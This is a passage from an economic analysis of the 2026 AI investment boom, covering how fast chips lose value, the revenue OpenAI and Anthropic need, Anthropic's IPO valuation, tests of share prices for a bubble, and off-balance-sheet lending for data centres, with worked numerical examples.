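The owners of the chips, whether hyperscalers, AI cloud companies or developers, need to recover the purchase price plus a return. If the chips earn the same amount every year, that amount is

annual earnings = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the price of the chips, r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the number of years the chips last. At a 10% cost of capital, $100 billion of chips must earn about $26 billion a year if they last five years. In the first year, $10 billion of this is the investors' return and the other $16 billion repays part of the price. The return is smaller in the second year because less money is outstanding, so the repayment is larger, and after five years the investors have recovered everything.

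If the chips last only three years, they must earn about $40 billion a year after the owner has paid for electricity and staff. The owner also needs a return on the building, though it lasts much longer.

The formula assumes steady earnings, which is optimistic. Chips that last six years would still have to earn about $39 billion in their first year if their earnings then fell 25% a year because customers preferred newer ones.

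### How fast chips lose value

Chips can stop being worth running long before they break. New chips do more work with the same electricity, so a data centre that can't get more power may earn more by replacing old chips that still work. But when computing capacity is scarce, customers rent whatever is available, and old chips can handle less demanding requests for years. Cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100 in 2025, five years after its launch.

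The dispute affects reported profit through depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's price over its expected life. For example, $100 billion of chips would have to earn $26.4 billion a year after running costs to break even over a five-year life. If the chips earn that much and the owner depreciates them over six years, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year and the owner reports a yearly profit of $9.7 billion before interest and tax. Depreciating them over three years raises the annual charge to $33.3 billion and turns that profit into a loss of $6.9 billion.

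The choice of schedule doesn't change how much cash the chips bring in. If chips that cost $100 billion last only three years, their owner will have collected $79 billion from them. An owner who chose a six-year schedule will have reported $29 billion of profit by then and must write off the remaining $50 billion of the cost.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits in this way. He argued that they were assuming longer lives for equipment that Nvidia was replacing with new products every two or three years. But a new product doesn't make the old one worthless, so a chip's useful life can be longer than the product cycle. The companies disagree with each other about how long their equipment will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from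 six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

Rental prices for chips of different ages would be better evidence than either side's assumptions. Recent signals conflict. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term computing in the third quarter, but in early December a headline on The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) pointed to unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. A lasting fall in rental prices would strengthen Burry's case, but a brief one might only mean that a new generation of chips had arrived.

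### The revenue needed and the revenue earned

Goldman Sachs forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. If that money is split as it is on Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, about $680 billion goes on computing equipment and $320 billion on buildings and power. At a 10% cost of capital, and with buildings that last 20 years, the 2026 investment would have to earn roughly $220 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years and $310 billion if it lasts three. The investment planned for 2027 will have to earn a return as well.

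OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That excludes revenue from the AI services of Google, Microsoft and smaller developers, and any extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Meta. But the two developers must also cover staff and other costs, so only part of their revenue can reach the owners of the chips. Adding the cloud companies' sales to developers would count the same money twice.

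Today's revenue is too small to cover the spending, but many of the chips bought in 2026 won't be in use until later, so revenue in 2027 and 2028 is a fairer comparison. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If it does, and Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level, the two companies would take in about $173 billion in 2027. Even then, OpenAI expects to use $40 billion more cash than it generates that year. Its forecasts also deserve some caution, since The Information reports that it will burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had predicted.

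Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic alone needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments. A simple calculation supports this. The $895 billion in commitments, spread evenly over ten years, is about $90 billion a year. If Anthropic needs two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing, roughly the second-quarter ratio, it has to take in $180 billion a year, compared with the $68 billion implied by its latest quarter. If the payments fall within six years, it needs about $300 billion a year.

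Whether Anthropic can cover the commitments in the example above depends on how sharply its growth slows. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. If it grows by 25% a quarter, its revenue will be running at about $405 billion a year by autumn 2028, which would comfortably cover the commitments. At 10% a quarter, it would be about $146 billion, which would not be enough.

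### Demand, prices and customers' returns

Optimists can point to the growth in customer spending. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully. Lorica reports net revenue retention of 900%, meaning that the same group of customers was spending nine times as much as a year before, though many had started small. Such rapid growth suggests that customers find the product useful.

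Explanations for the slower third quarter differ. Williams suggests that demand for Anthropic's products, especially its coding tool, may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models temporarily lost ground to OpenAI's and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, demand for AI as a whole may still be strong, but customers are quick to switch to a competitor, which makes it harder for any one developer to keep its prices high. Anthropic has time to adapt, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September and has since raised about $100 billion from its share offering.

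Price cuts and contractual discounts have done limited damage so far. They took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. A price war would do more damage. A developer that charges $1 for a request costing 15 cents to serve keeps 85 cents. If it halves the price, it keeps 35 cents and has to serve 2.4 times as many requests to make the same profit, unless better chips or software reduce the cost.

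Open-weight models increase that pressure. Anyone can download and run one without paying the company that trained it, so cloud companies can compete to offer the same model at little more than the cost of running it. Lorica expects more businesses to use these models for at least some of their work. Developers of the best models can still charge more for difficult tasks, but only if customers find the better results worth the higher price.

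The evidence on what customers gain from AI is mixed. In one study of about 5,000 customer-support workers, an AI assistant helped them solve around 15% more problems per hour. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since both studies, so neither measures today's benefits, but the second is a reason to distrust customers' own estimates. Some organisations have already cut back on AI because of usage costs, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

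AI revenue from programming may also be a poor guide to revenue from other work. Lorica points out that when software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it and so use more AI. But an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. AI could save the insurer a lot of money while adding relatively little to an AI developer's revenue.

### Who keeps the gains

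Suppose a request saves a business $100 of staff time and costs a developer $10 to serve. If two developers offer equally good models, they will tend to undercut each other until the price is close to $10. The business then keeps almost $90 of the savings, and neither developer has much left to pay for training. If one model is worth $20 more to the customer than the other, its developer can charge up to about $30. The developer's profit therefore depends on how much better its model is than the next-best one, not on the full $100 that AI saves.

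Anthropic's results show that such a lead can be very profitable but doesn't last long, since most of the company's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Repaying 20-year leases would take revenue from a long series of models, each of which has to earn back its training costs before competitors catch up.

A developer could escape this race if customers built their work around its products and found switching expensive, or if training costs drove out most competitors. Anthropic is trying to keep its customers by offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. But if many developers survive with similar models, falling prices could spread AI through the economy while the investors who paid for the chips lose money.

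## What AI share prices assume

Shareholders own the profit left after an AI company has paid its suppliers, staff and lenders. American shares became cheaper during 2026 by the most widely quoted measure, price relative to forecast profits, because analysts raised their forecasts faster than prices rose. The argument about a bubble now depends less on prices than on whether those profits will last.

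### Measures of how expensive shares are

The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, is a share's price divided by a year's profit per share. An investor who pays $200 for a share that earns $10 a year pays 20 times earnings. The ratio can use past earnings, which are known but soon out of date at a fast-growing company, or expected earnings, usually analysts' forecasts for the next twelve months, which may be wrong. The economist Robert Shiller's version, CAPE, divides the price by average profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation, so one unusual year has little effect.

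The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* estimates it by dividing expected earnings by the share price, then subtracting the ten-year government bond yield after inflation. A share priced at 20 times expected earnings is expected to earn 5% of its price a year. If the bond yields 2% after inflation, the premium is three percentage points. A low premium means that investors accept little compensation for risk.

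The table compares recent values with those of March 2000, when the dot-com boom peaked. The S&P 500's current ratio of price to expected earnings is from 5 November and comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Its ratio of price to past earnings is the index's level on 2 December divided by the $367 a share its companies are on course to earn in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Both values for the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, come from The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or Appropriately Enthusiastic?*, an undated article that probably predates this year's fall in valuations.

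| | March 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, price to past year's earnings | about 30 | about 20 |
| S&P 500, price to expected earnings | about 25 | 17.7 |
| S&P 500, price to ten-year average earnings | about 43 | probably high 30s |
| S&P 500, equity risk premium | about zero | positive but historically low |
| Nasdaq 100, price to expected earnings | 60 | 32 |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | about 27% | about 40% (end of 2025) |

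The ten-year figure is a rough update of the CAPE ratio, which stood near 40 in late 2025. The index has since risen by about 8%, but the ten-year average of earnings has probably risen by more, because record profits in 2026 replaced the much lower ones of 2016.

Shares look about 30% cheaper than in March 2000 relative to expected earnings, but nearly as expensive relative to average earnings over the past ten years. The two measures differ so much because expected profits are now about double the average of the past decade. The ratio based on expected earnings is the better guide if the recent jump in profits is permanent, while the ten-year ratio is better if a temporary spending boom has inflated them. But Leger (2026) argues in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* that a high ten-year ratio signals lower long-term returns, not an imminent crash.

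Even after the year's fall, the S&P 500's price-to-expected-earnings ratio was above its historical median, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report. 24/7 Wall St. puts the ratio below its ten-year average of 19.1. Both can be true because the Fed's history goes back to 1989 and includes many years when shares were cheaper, while shares were expensive throughout the past decade. The Fed also found the equity risk premium near the low end of its historical range. Government bond yields had risen markedly since its spring report, so shares were still not cheap relative to bonds, even though they had become cheaper relative to profits.

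All of this relies on analysts' forecasts. Analysts expect S&P 500 companies to earn $427.70 a share in 2027, 17% more than in 2026. MarketWatch reports that over the past 25 years, such forecasts made a year ahead were too high by an average of 5.9%. Correcting for that would raise the price-to-earnings ratio by only about one point. But forecasts are least accurate in bad years. In 2001, S&P 500 companies' profits fell by about 30%. If profits in 2027 were 30% below the forecast, investors who bought at early December's prices would have paid about 25 times earnings, the same as in March 2000.

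### A few companies' weight in the index

Based on market values listed in *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026), the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) were worth $20.5 trillion together in March 2026, roughly a third of the S&P 500. Index funds buy shares in proportion to their market value, so about $100 of every $300 a saver puts into an S&P 500 fund goes to these seven companies. If their shares fell by 30% and all others stayed the same, the index would fall by about 10%, enough to count as a correction.

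AI's influence on the index extends beyond these seven companies. Euronews (2025) reported that since ChatGPT's launch, AI-related shares had accounted for about 75% of the S&P 500's returns and 80% of its earnings growth.

Valuations vary widely among the seven. City AM's *AI bubble fears* put Tesla at 263 times past earnings, a price that could be justified only by businesses it has not yet built. In March, Nvidia was worth about 17 times its annualised profit for the quarter to October. In March 2000, Cisco, which sold the equipment that directed internet traffic and was briefly the world's most valuable company, traded at more than 100 times expected earnings.

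### What a small change in expected growth does

The textbook formula values a share at D/(r − g), next year's payment to shareholders divided by the gap between required return and growth. If the company pays out a fixed fraction of its profit, D equals that fraction times next year's profit. Dividing the share's value by that profit gives

P/E = payout / (r − g)

Suppose a company pays out 50% of its profit and investors require a return of 8% a year. If they expect growth of 6% a year, the price-to-earnings ratio is 0.5/0.02, or 25. If they lower their expectation to 5%, it is 0.5/0.03, or about 17. The share price falls by a third, although the company's current profit hasn't changed.

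| Expected growth | P/E if investors require 8% | P/E if investors require 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 6% | 25 | 16.7 |
| 7% | 50 | 25 |

A one-point rise in the required return, for instance because bonds pay more, lowers the price as much as a one-point fall in expected growth. The percentage drop is larger when expected growth is higher. Lowering expected growth from 7% to 6% halves the price, while lowering it from 5% to 4% reduces it by a quarter.

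Rearranging the formula also gives the growth rate that a price implies. With the same payout and required return, the S&P 500's ratio of 17.7 implies growth of 5.2% a year forever. The Nasdaq 100's ratio of 60 in 2000 implied 7.2%. The American economy has grown by about 4% to 5% a year in recent decades, including inflation, so companies growing at 7% would eventually outgrow the economy they sell to.

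A young AI company may grow very fast for some years and then slow down, but the formula assumes steady growth and gives no sensible answer if that growth exceeds the required return. The assumption also hides how little a short slump should affect the share price. Suppose the profit of the company priced at 25 times earnings is 30% below its expected path for two years and then returns to it. Shareholders lose payments worth 30% of one year's profit, or about 1% of the share price. If the price drops by a third on such news, investors have either lowered their expectations for the distant future or sold for some other reason.

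The formula also leaves out the investment that growth requires. A company that keeps half its profit and earns 12% a year on what it reinvests will grow by 6% a year. If new projects earn only 10%, it will grow by 5%. Hyperscalers are putting almost all their operating cash into capital expenditure, so returns on new data centres modestly below expectations could cause the one-third fall in the example above, even if search, advertising and ordinary cloud services did as well as ever.

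The formula also leaves out buyers who overpay because they expect to resell at a higher price. Statisticians have tried to detect these buyers' influence in share prices.

### Testing prices for a bubble

The best-known test comes from the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who published it in 2015. Changes in share prices are normally close to unpredictable. In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further, so percentage gains grow as the price rises. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simplified version of the equation behind the test:

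change in y = α + β × (previous y) + effect of recent changes + random error

Here y can be the logarithm of the share price and α is a constant. If β is zero, the level of the price doesn't help predict its next move. If β is above zero, the price is "explosive", meaning that it tends to rise faster the higher it is. Researchers estimate the equation over many periods with different start and end dates, take the strongest result and compare it with what random price movements would produce. Searching many periods lets them find and date a bubble that began and burst within the data.

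Basele, Phillips and Shi applied the test to data from January 2017 to January 2025 in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (2025). From December 2022 onwards, they found bubbles in the Nasdaq market and in all of the Magnificent Seven except Apple. In *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), they warn that index fund investors may be less diversified than they think.

Sarkar and Wells argue that such tests can misclassify volatile prices as explosive. An early version of the test found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies they studied between 2022 and 2026, a result they consider implausible. Their own version, which allows volatility to change over time, finds bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron that began in autumn 2025 and were still under way when the data ended in 2026. It finds none in the Nasdaq index since 2020.

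The same method dates a bubble in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024. Yet in November 2024 the shares cost more than at any time during that period, and by March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion. The method detected accelerating prices, which aren't the same as prices well above what future earnings justify.

New technology can make share prices accelerate without any speculation. If investors foresee several years of unusually fast profit growth, the fair price accelerates as those years approach. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated share prices with this kind of technology boom and no bubble. The standard bubble test gave a positive result in at least 93% of the simulated histories, when it should have done so in about 5%.

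They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. Using data from 2006 to 2019, they estimated how the Nasdaq index moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology, and used that relationship to predict a fair price for 2020 to 2025. They tested the gap between the actual and predicted prices for signs of a bubble and found none. The index was on average about 17% below its predicted level. The same approach found a bubble in the last months of the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, though that result was sensitive to the choice of data.

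Counting investment as evidence of value weakens these estimates. A 1% rise in technology investment goes with a 2.1% rise in the Nasdaq's estimated fair price, so the AI spending boom raises that estimate even if the spending later proves wasteful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback could hide a bubble, so their result doesn't rule one out.

The results also depend on the data. Using monthly prices since 1975, Chen and colleagues found no bubble in the Nasdaq after 2020, even with the standard test. For now, these tests are better evidence that a few companies' shares rose unusually fast than that the whole market is overpriced.

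### What a buyer of Anthropic has to believe

Anthropic hasn't been profitable long enough to have a useful price-earnings ratio, so its share offering shows more directly what AI investors are paying for. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70–78. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a record for a first share offering. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff. A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

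Buyers paid a price that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If they want a return of 8% a year and receive no dividends for five years, the company has to be worth $2.2 trillion in late 2031. If investors then pay 25 times earnings, it needs a yearly profit of about $88 billion. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it needs yearly revenue of about $350 billion, five times the current rate. That is nearly twice the roughly $180 billion it would need to cover its computing commitments if it spread them over ten years.

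Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 39% a year, less than the 47% it grew in the latest quarter alone. Keeping a quarter of revenue as profit may be harder, because the company just made an operating loss and has to keep training new models. The target also rises under less generous assumptions. If investors in 2031 pay only 17 times earnings, Anthropic needs revenue of about $520 billion. If there is a one-in-three chance that the shares become worthless, the company would have to be worth 50% more if it succeeds, or $3.3 trillion. Selling more shares to pay for computing would raise the target further. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", given how little is known about the size of the market and Anthropic's defences against competitors.

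Later trading shows how unsettled opinion is. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They then slid while other AI shares rose (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). By 2 December they had risen 34% in a week (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*) to about $113, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, half a trillion more than a week earlier. Such a swing more likely reflects changing opinions about the 2030s than news about current sales.

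The market price is also less informative than it looks, because only about one in eighteen shares (980 million) were on offer. Early investors and staff often agree not to sell for some months after an offering. When those restrictions end, many more shares may come onto the market, and the price will have to be low enough to attract buyers for them too.

### Whether the profits depend on the boom

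The strongest argument against comparing 2026 with 2000 is that today's largest technology companies are among the most profitable in history, while many companies that went public in the late 1990s had little revenue and no profit. The Daily Upside makes this argument, citing the profits and sound finances of Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet. Apple earns most of its money from phones, Alphabet from advertising and Microsoft from business software and cloud services, as they did before the AI boom.

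But the shares of some profitable companies also collapsed in the crash that began in 2000. Cisco earned $2.7 billion in its financial year to July 2000 by selling equipment to telecoms and internet companies that were spending heavily. Those customers then cut back, and Cisco made a loss the following year. Its shares fell by more than 85% and did not regain their peak until December 2025. Nvidia's profit also comes mostly from other companies' capital expenditure, so its low price-earnings ratio is weak evidence that its shares are cheap. If its chip sales halved and its profit fell in proportion, the March price would be about 34 times earnings instead of 17.

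Accounting rules also make a spending boom look profitable at first, because the seller of a chip records the whole sale at once while the buyer depreciates it over several years. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips a year for six years, then stops. It depreciates each year's chips over six years, and the chip designer earns a 75% gross margin. The table shows the effect on the two companies' combined profit, before any revenue from AI users.

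| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 7, after purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer's gross profit | +75 | +75 | +75 | 0 |
| Cloud company's depreciation | −17 | −50 | −100 | −83 |
| Combined effect | +58 | +25 | −25 | −83 |

In the first year the pair reports $58 billion of extra profit, though together they have only moved money from one to the other and paid to make the chips. By the sixth year they need revenue from AI users to avoid a loss. That point comes later if spending keeps growing. In this example, the combined effect on profit stays positive if spending grows by more than about 13% a year, and hyperscalers' capital expenditure is growing several times faster than that. The effect on the S&P 500 is smaller than the example suggests, because part of the money goes to foreign suppliers and construction firms whose profits don't count towards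 the index.

Rising AI valuations also add to profits directly. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, and Nvidia has recorded similar gains on its own investments. Analysts can exclude such gains, but they can't easily tell how much of a chip designer's ordinary profit would remain in a slowdown.

A cut in AI spending would immediately reduce Nvidia's sales. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would keep their older businesses and spend less cash, but depreciation on chips they had already bought would reduce their reported profits for years. Their shares could still fall if investors had been counting on AI for growth.

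## Who has lent the money, and what stays off the balance sheet

Shareholders would bear the first losses if AI profits disappointed, but lenders now have a lot at risk too. The biggest technology companies borrowed heavily in 2026 and have also signed leases, purchase contracts and guarantees whose face value is almost four times their recorded debt. Much of that total will never become a loss, so the headline figures can overstate the danger.

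### Why cash-rich companies borrow

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public more than twenty years ago, according to 龙 in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*. A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. If its operations bring in $50 billion of cash in a quarter and it spends $55 billion on chips, its free cash flow is minus $5 billion, but depreciating the chips over six years reduces that quarter's profit by little more than $2 billion. The company still has to get the other $5 billion from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

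The economist Furman (2026) reports in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that capital expenditure by the five biggest AI spenders equalled about half of their operating cash flow in 2024 and 95% over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of their capital expenditure in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

Judging by these figures, the companies borrow partly by choice. For every $100 of operating cash, they spent $95 on capital projects and borrowed roughly $32, leaving about $37 for dividends, share buybacks, stakes in AI developers and savings. (These amounts are approximate because the periods differ slightly.) Debt can be attractive even to a company with spare cash because interest is tax-deductible, lenders to a strong company accept lower returns than shareholders do, and a 20-year loan spreads the cost of a building over the years in which it earns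 money.

In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, predicted in *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, 2026) that investment needs would outgrow operating cash and that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers, would play a rapidly growing role. In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of the spending.

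### How a data centre gets its money

In a typical off-balance-sheet deal, investment funds and industry sponsors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or promises to buy the capacity (Insurance Journal, 2026). The vehicle repays its lenders from the rent. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's commitment works much like a debt but mostly stays off its balance sheet.

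The vehicle limits what each side can lose. If the project fails, its lenders can take the building but generally can't claim the sponsors' other property, and a failed sponsor's creditors can't take the building. A hyperscaler that doesn't control the vehicle doesn't have to record the vehicle's debt as its own.

The building and power supply for Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion, excluding chips. For example, the sponsors might put in $0.6 billion and banks might lend the other $2 billion during construction. This loan is risky because the project earns nothing yet and a long delay may let the tenant cancel. Once the building opens and the rent starts, the vehicle sells $2 billion of long-term debt to repay the banks.

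The vehicle can divide the long-term debt into slices to suit different investors. Suppose it sells $1.5 billion of senior debt at 6% interest and $0.5 billion of junior debt at 10%. The senior lenders have first claim on the rent and the building, which suits an insurer that wants steady income for decades. The junior lenders accept more risk for a higher rate. If the tenant leaves soon after the building opens and the lenders have to sell it, the losses fall as follows.

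| Sale price of the $2.6bn building | Sponsors lose | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.2bn | $0.4bn | 0 | 0 |
| $1.8bn | $0.6bn | $0.2bn | 0 |
| $1.2bn | $0.6bn | $0.5bn | $0.3bn |

The lenders may prefer to find another tenant. Repaying both slices over 20 years would require about $190 million a year. If the original rent, after running costs, was $250 million a year, a new tenant would have to pay at least three-quarters as much for the lenders to be repaid in full and on time.

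Meta kept the debt for its $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana off its balance sheet through a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The project's bonds had a strong A+ rating and yielded 6.58%, which Furman says was 2¼ percentage points more than the US government paid.

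Meta's first lease at Hyperion lasts only four years, with options to renew, while the lenders need far longer to recover their money. Meta therefore gave the venture a capped residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, it pays part of the shortfall. This gives Meta a way out that an ordinary borrower doesn't have, and leaves the lenders with any loss above the cap. Such exit clauses are common enough that the BIS drew attention to them in its June 2026 annual report, according to 张's *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*.

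Lenders have since become warier. 龙 reports that by July 2026 the cost of borrowing for Meta's $12 billion data centre in Texas had risen close to that of junk bonds, which are issued by borrowers that rating agencies consider speculative.

### Loans against chips and contracts

AI cloud companies have weaker credit than hyperscalers, so they offer lenders their chips and their customers' contracts as security. In an early loan of this kind, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips in 2023. Typically, the borrower places the chips and the contract in a special-purpose vehicle. The customer's payments go into an account that the lenders control, and the borrower gets what remains after the loan payment. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell or rent them.

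For a lender, a take-or-pay contract with Microsoft is nearly as good as a Microsoft bond, provided the cloud company delivers the computing on time. A contract with an AI developer that relies on investors' money is much weaker. The chips matter most when the contract fails, and the lenders' loss then depends on how quickly the loan has been paid down.

Suppose lenders provide $800 million at 10% interest against $1 billion of chips. The customer defaults after two years, and the chips sell for $400 million. If the loan was to be repaid over five years, the borrower still owes about $525 million and the lenders lose about $125 million. If it was to be repaid over eight years, the borrower owes about $653 million and the lenders lose about $253 million. In this example, the lenders would have been better off with quick repayment, even at a lower interest rate.

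Chips and contracts also tend to lose value together, because weak demand for AI hurts both. Chip designers often give lenders residual value guarantees, according to 樊, but these only shift part of the loss to a company that also depends heavily on AI demand.

Lenders may also have less security than they think. The BIS warned in June that companies disclose little about these deals and that the same asset may back more than one loan. Constantin (2026) also highlights this risk in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. For example, one lender might rely on a set of chips and another on the income from renting out the same chips. If the borrower failed, there wouldn't be enough to repay them both.

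### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability had a new section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports its main figures. The last three rows of the table cover Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

| Measure | Amount | For comparison |
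|---|---|---|
| AI-related debt issued in 2026, to October | more than $680 billion | $130 billion in all of 2023 |
| Share of investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies | about 31% | less than 6% in 2023 |
| AI-related public debt outstanding | more than $1.1 trillion | leaves out private credit |
| Seven companies' recorded debt | about $800 billion | |
| Seven companies' leases not yet begun | more than $1 trillion | $662 billion at five hyperscalers, end of 2025 |
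| Seven companies' guarantees and purchase contracts | more than $2 trillion | |

The rating agency Moody's estimated the $662 billion figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in February. The two lease figures cover different companies, but the gap between them suggests that hyperscalers signed new leases much faster than previously signed ones began.

The 31% share affects people who have never chosen to lend to an AI company. A fund that bought new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies in 2026, in proportion to what they issued, would have put almost a third of its money for those bonds into AI. In August, ECB economists raised a similar concern about hyperscalers selling bonds in euros, which they thought could concentrate European investors' money in American technology and make borrowing harder for other firms. But Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European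 Parliament in November that investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly, with only small and temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing.

### Why the commitments can't be added to the debt

Under American accounting rules, a company that leases an unfinished building puts the lease on its balance sheet only when the building is ready for use. It then records a liability for the rent and, as an asset, the right to use the building. The lease stays off the balance sheet until then because the company hasn't received what it promised to pay for, and it may owe nothing if the landlord never delivers. A company that borrows, by contrast, has already received the money and has to repay it.

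The Fed's lease figure is also undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next year. Rent of $50 million a year for 20 years adds up to $1 billion, but at 6% interest a tenant could cover it all by setting aside $573 million today. If the seven companies' $1 trillion of leases followed that pattern, they would be worth about $570 billion today, or somewhat less because many payments start years from now. That is around 70% of the companies' recorded debt, so leaving the leases out would be as misleading as counting them in full.

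Guarantees and purchase contracts are even less like debt. A guarantor may never have to pay, and a company with a purchase contract gets electricity or computing in return, much of which it would have bought anyway. So Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the total of more than $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value".

Adding the figures together would also count some money twice. When a hyperscaler signs a lease and the landlord borrows against it, the rent appears in the hyperscaler's commitments and the loan appears in the landlord's debts, but the landlord uses the rent to repay the loan.

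The ECB estimates that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026. Its methods differ from the Fed's, and it adds Anthropic to the Fed's seven companies. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments probably explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

### Who would lose first

In each project, the owners lose their money before any lender does. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private-credit funds hold the riskier debt. Business development companies lend mostly to medium-sized firms.

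Losses would affect these lenders at different speeds. A high-yield bond fund reprices its bonds daily and usually lets investors withdraw daily, so it may have to sell in a falling market. A life insurer can often wait, because most customers won't need their money for years, but defaults would still reduce its capital. Some private-credit funds can refuse withdrawals. According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, some funds were already restricting withdrawals, the prices of business development companies had fallen, and more money was leaving than arriving. Restrictions spare a fund from selling loans at low prices, but its investors can't withdraw their savings.

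The more the funds themselves have borrowed, the more easily their losses can spread to others. Business development companies have about one dollar of debt for every dollar of equity, according to Furman. At that ratio, a fund with $2 billion of loans would have to lose $1 billion before its own lenders lost anything. Before the 2008 crisis, some firms held risky assets worth 30 times their equity, so a loss of just over 3% on those assets could wipe out their equity.

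Other investors would absorb most of these losses before banks do, though banks also lend directly to some builders. The Fed puts the largest American banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion across large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and power utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total combines very different risks, such as a loan to Microsoft and a loan for a half-built data centre.

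If borrowers owing a quarter of the $1 trillion defaulted and the banks recovered half of that debt, the banks would lose $125 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after hypothetical losses of about $550 billion. The comparison is reassuring, but in a recession the banks would also lose money on credit cards, offices and ordinary business loans.

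Europe's banks have little direct exposure to private credit. FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* puts it at €62.5 billion, or 0.2% of their assets. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) summarises an ECB scenario in which disappointing AI revenue causes losses throughout private credit. In that scenario, pension funds lose 5–6% of their assets and insurers about 4%, while banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity. An insurer's equity is only a small fraction of its assets, so a 4% loss of assets is a much larger share of its equity.

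### How hidden risks can worsen a sell-off

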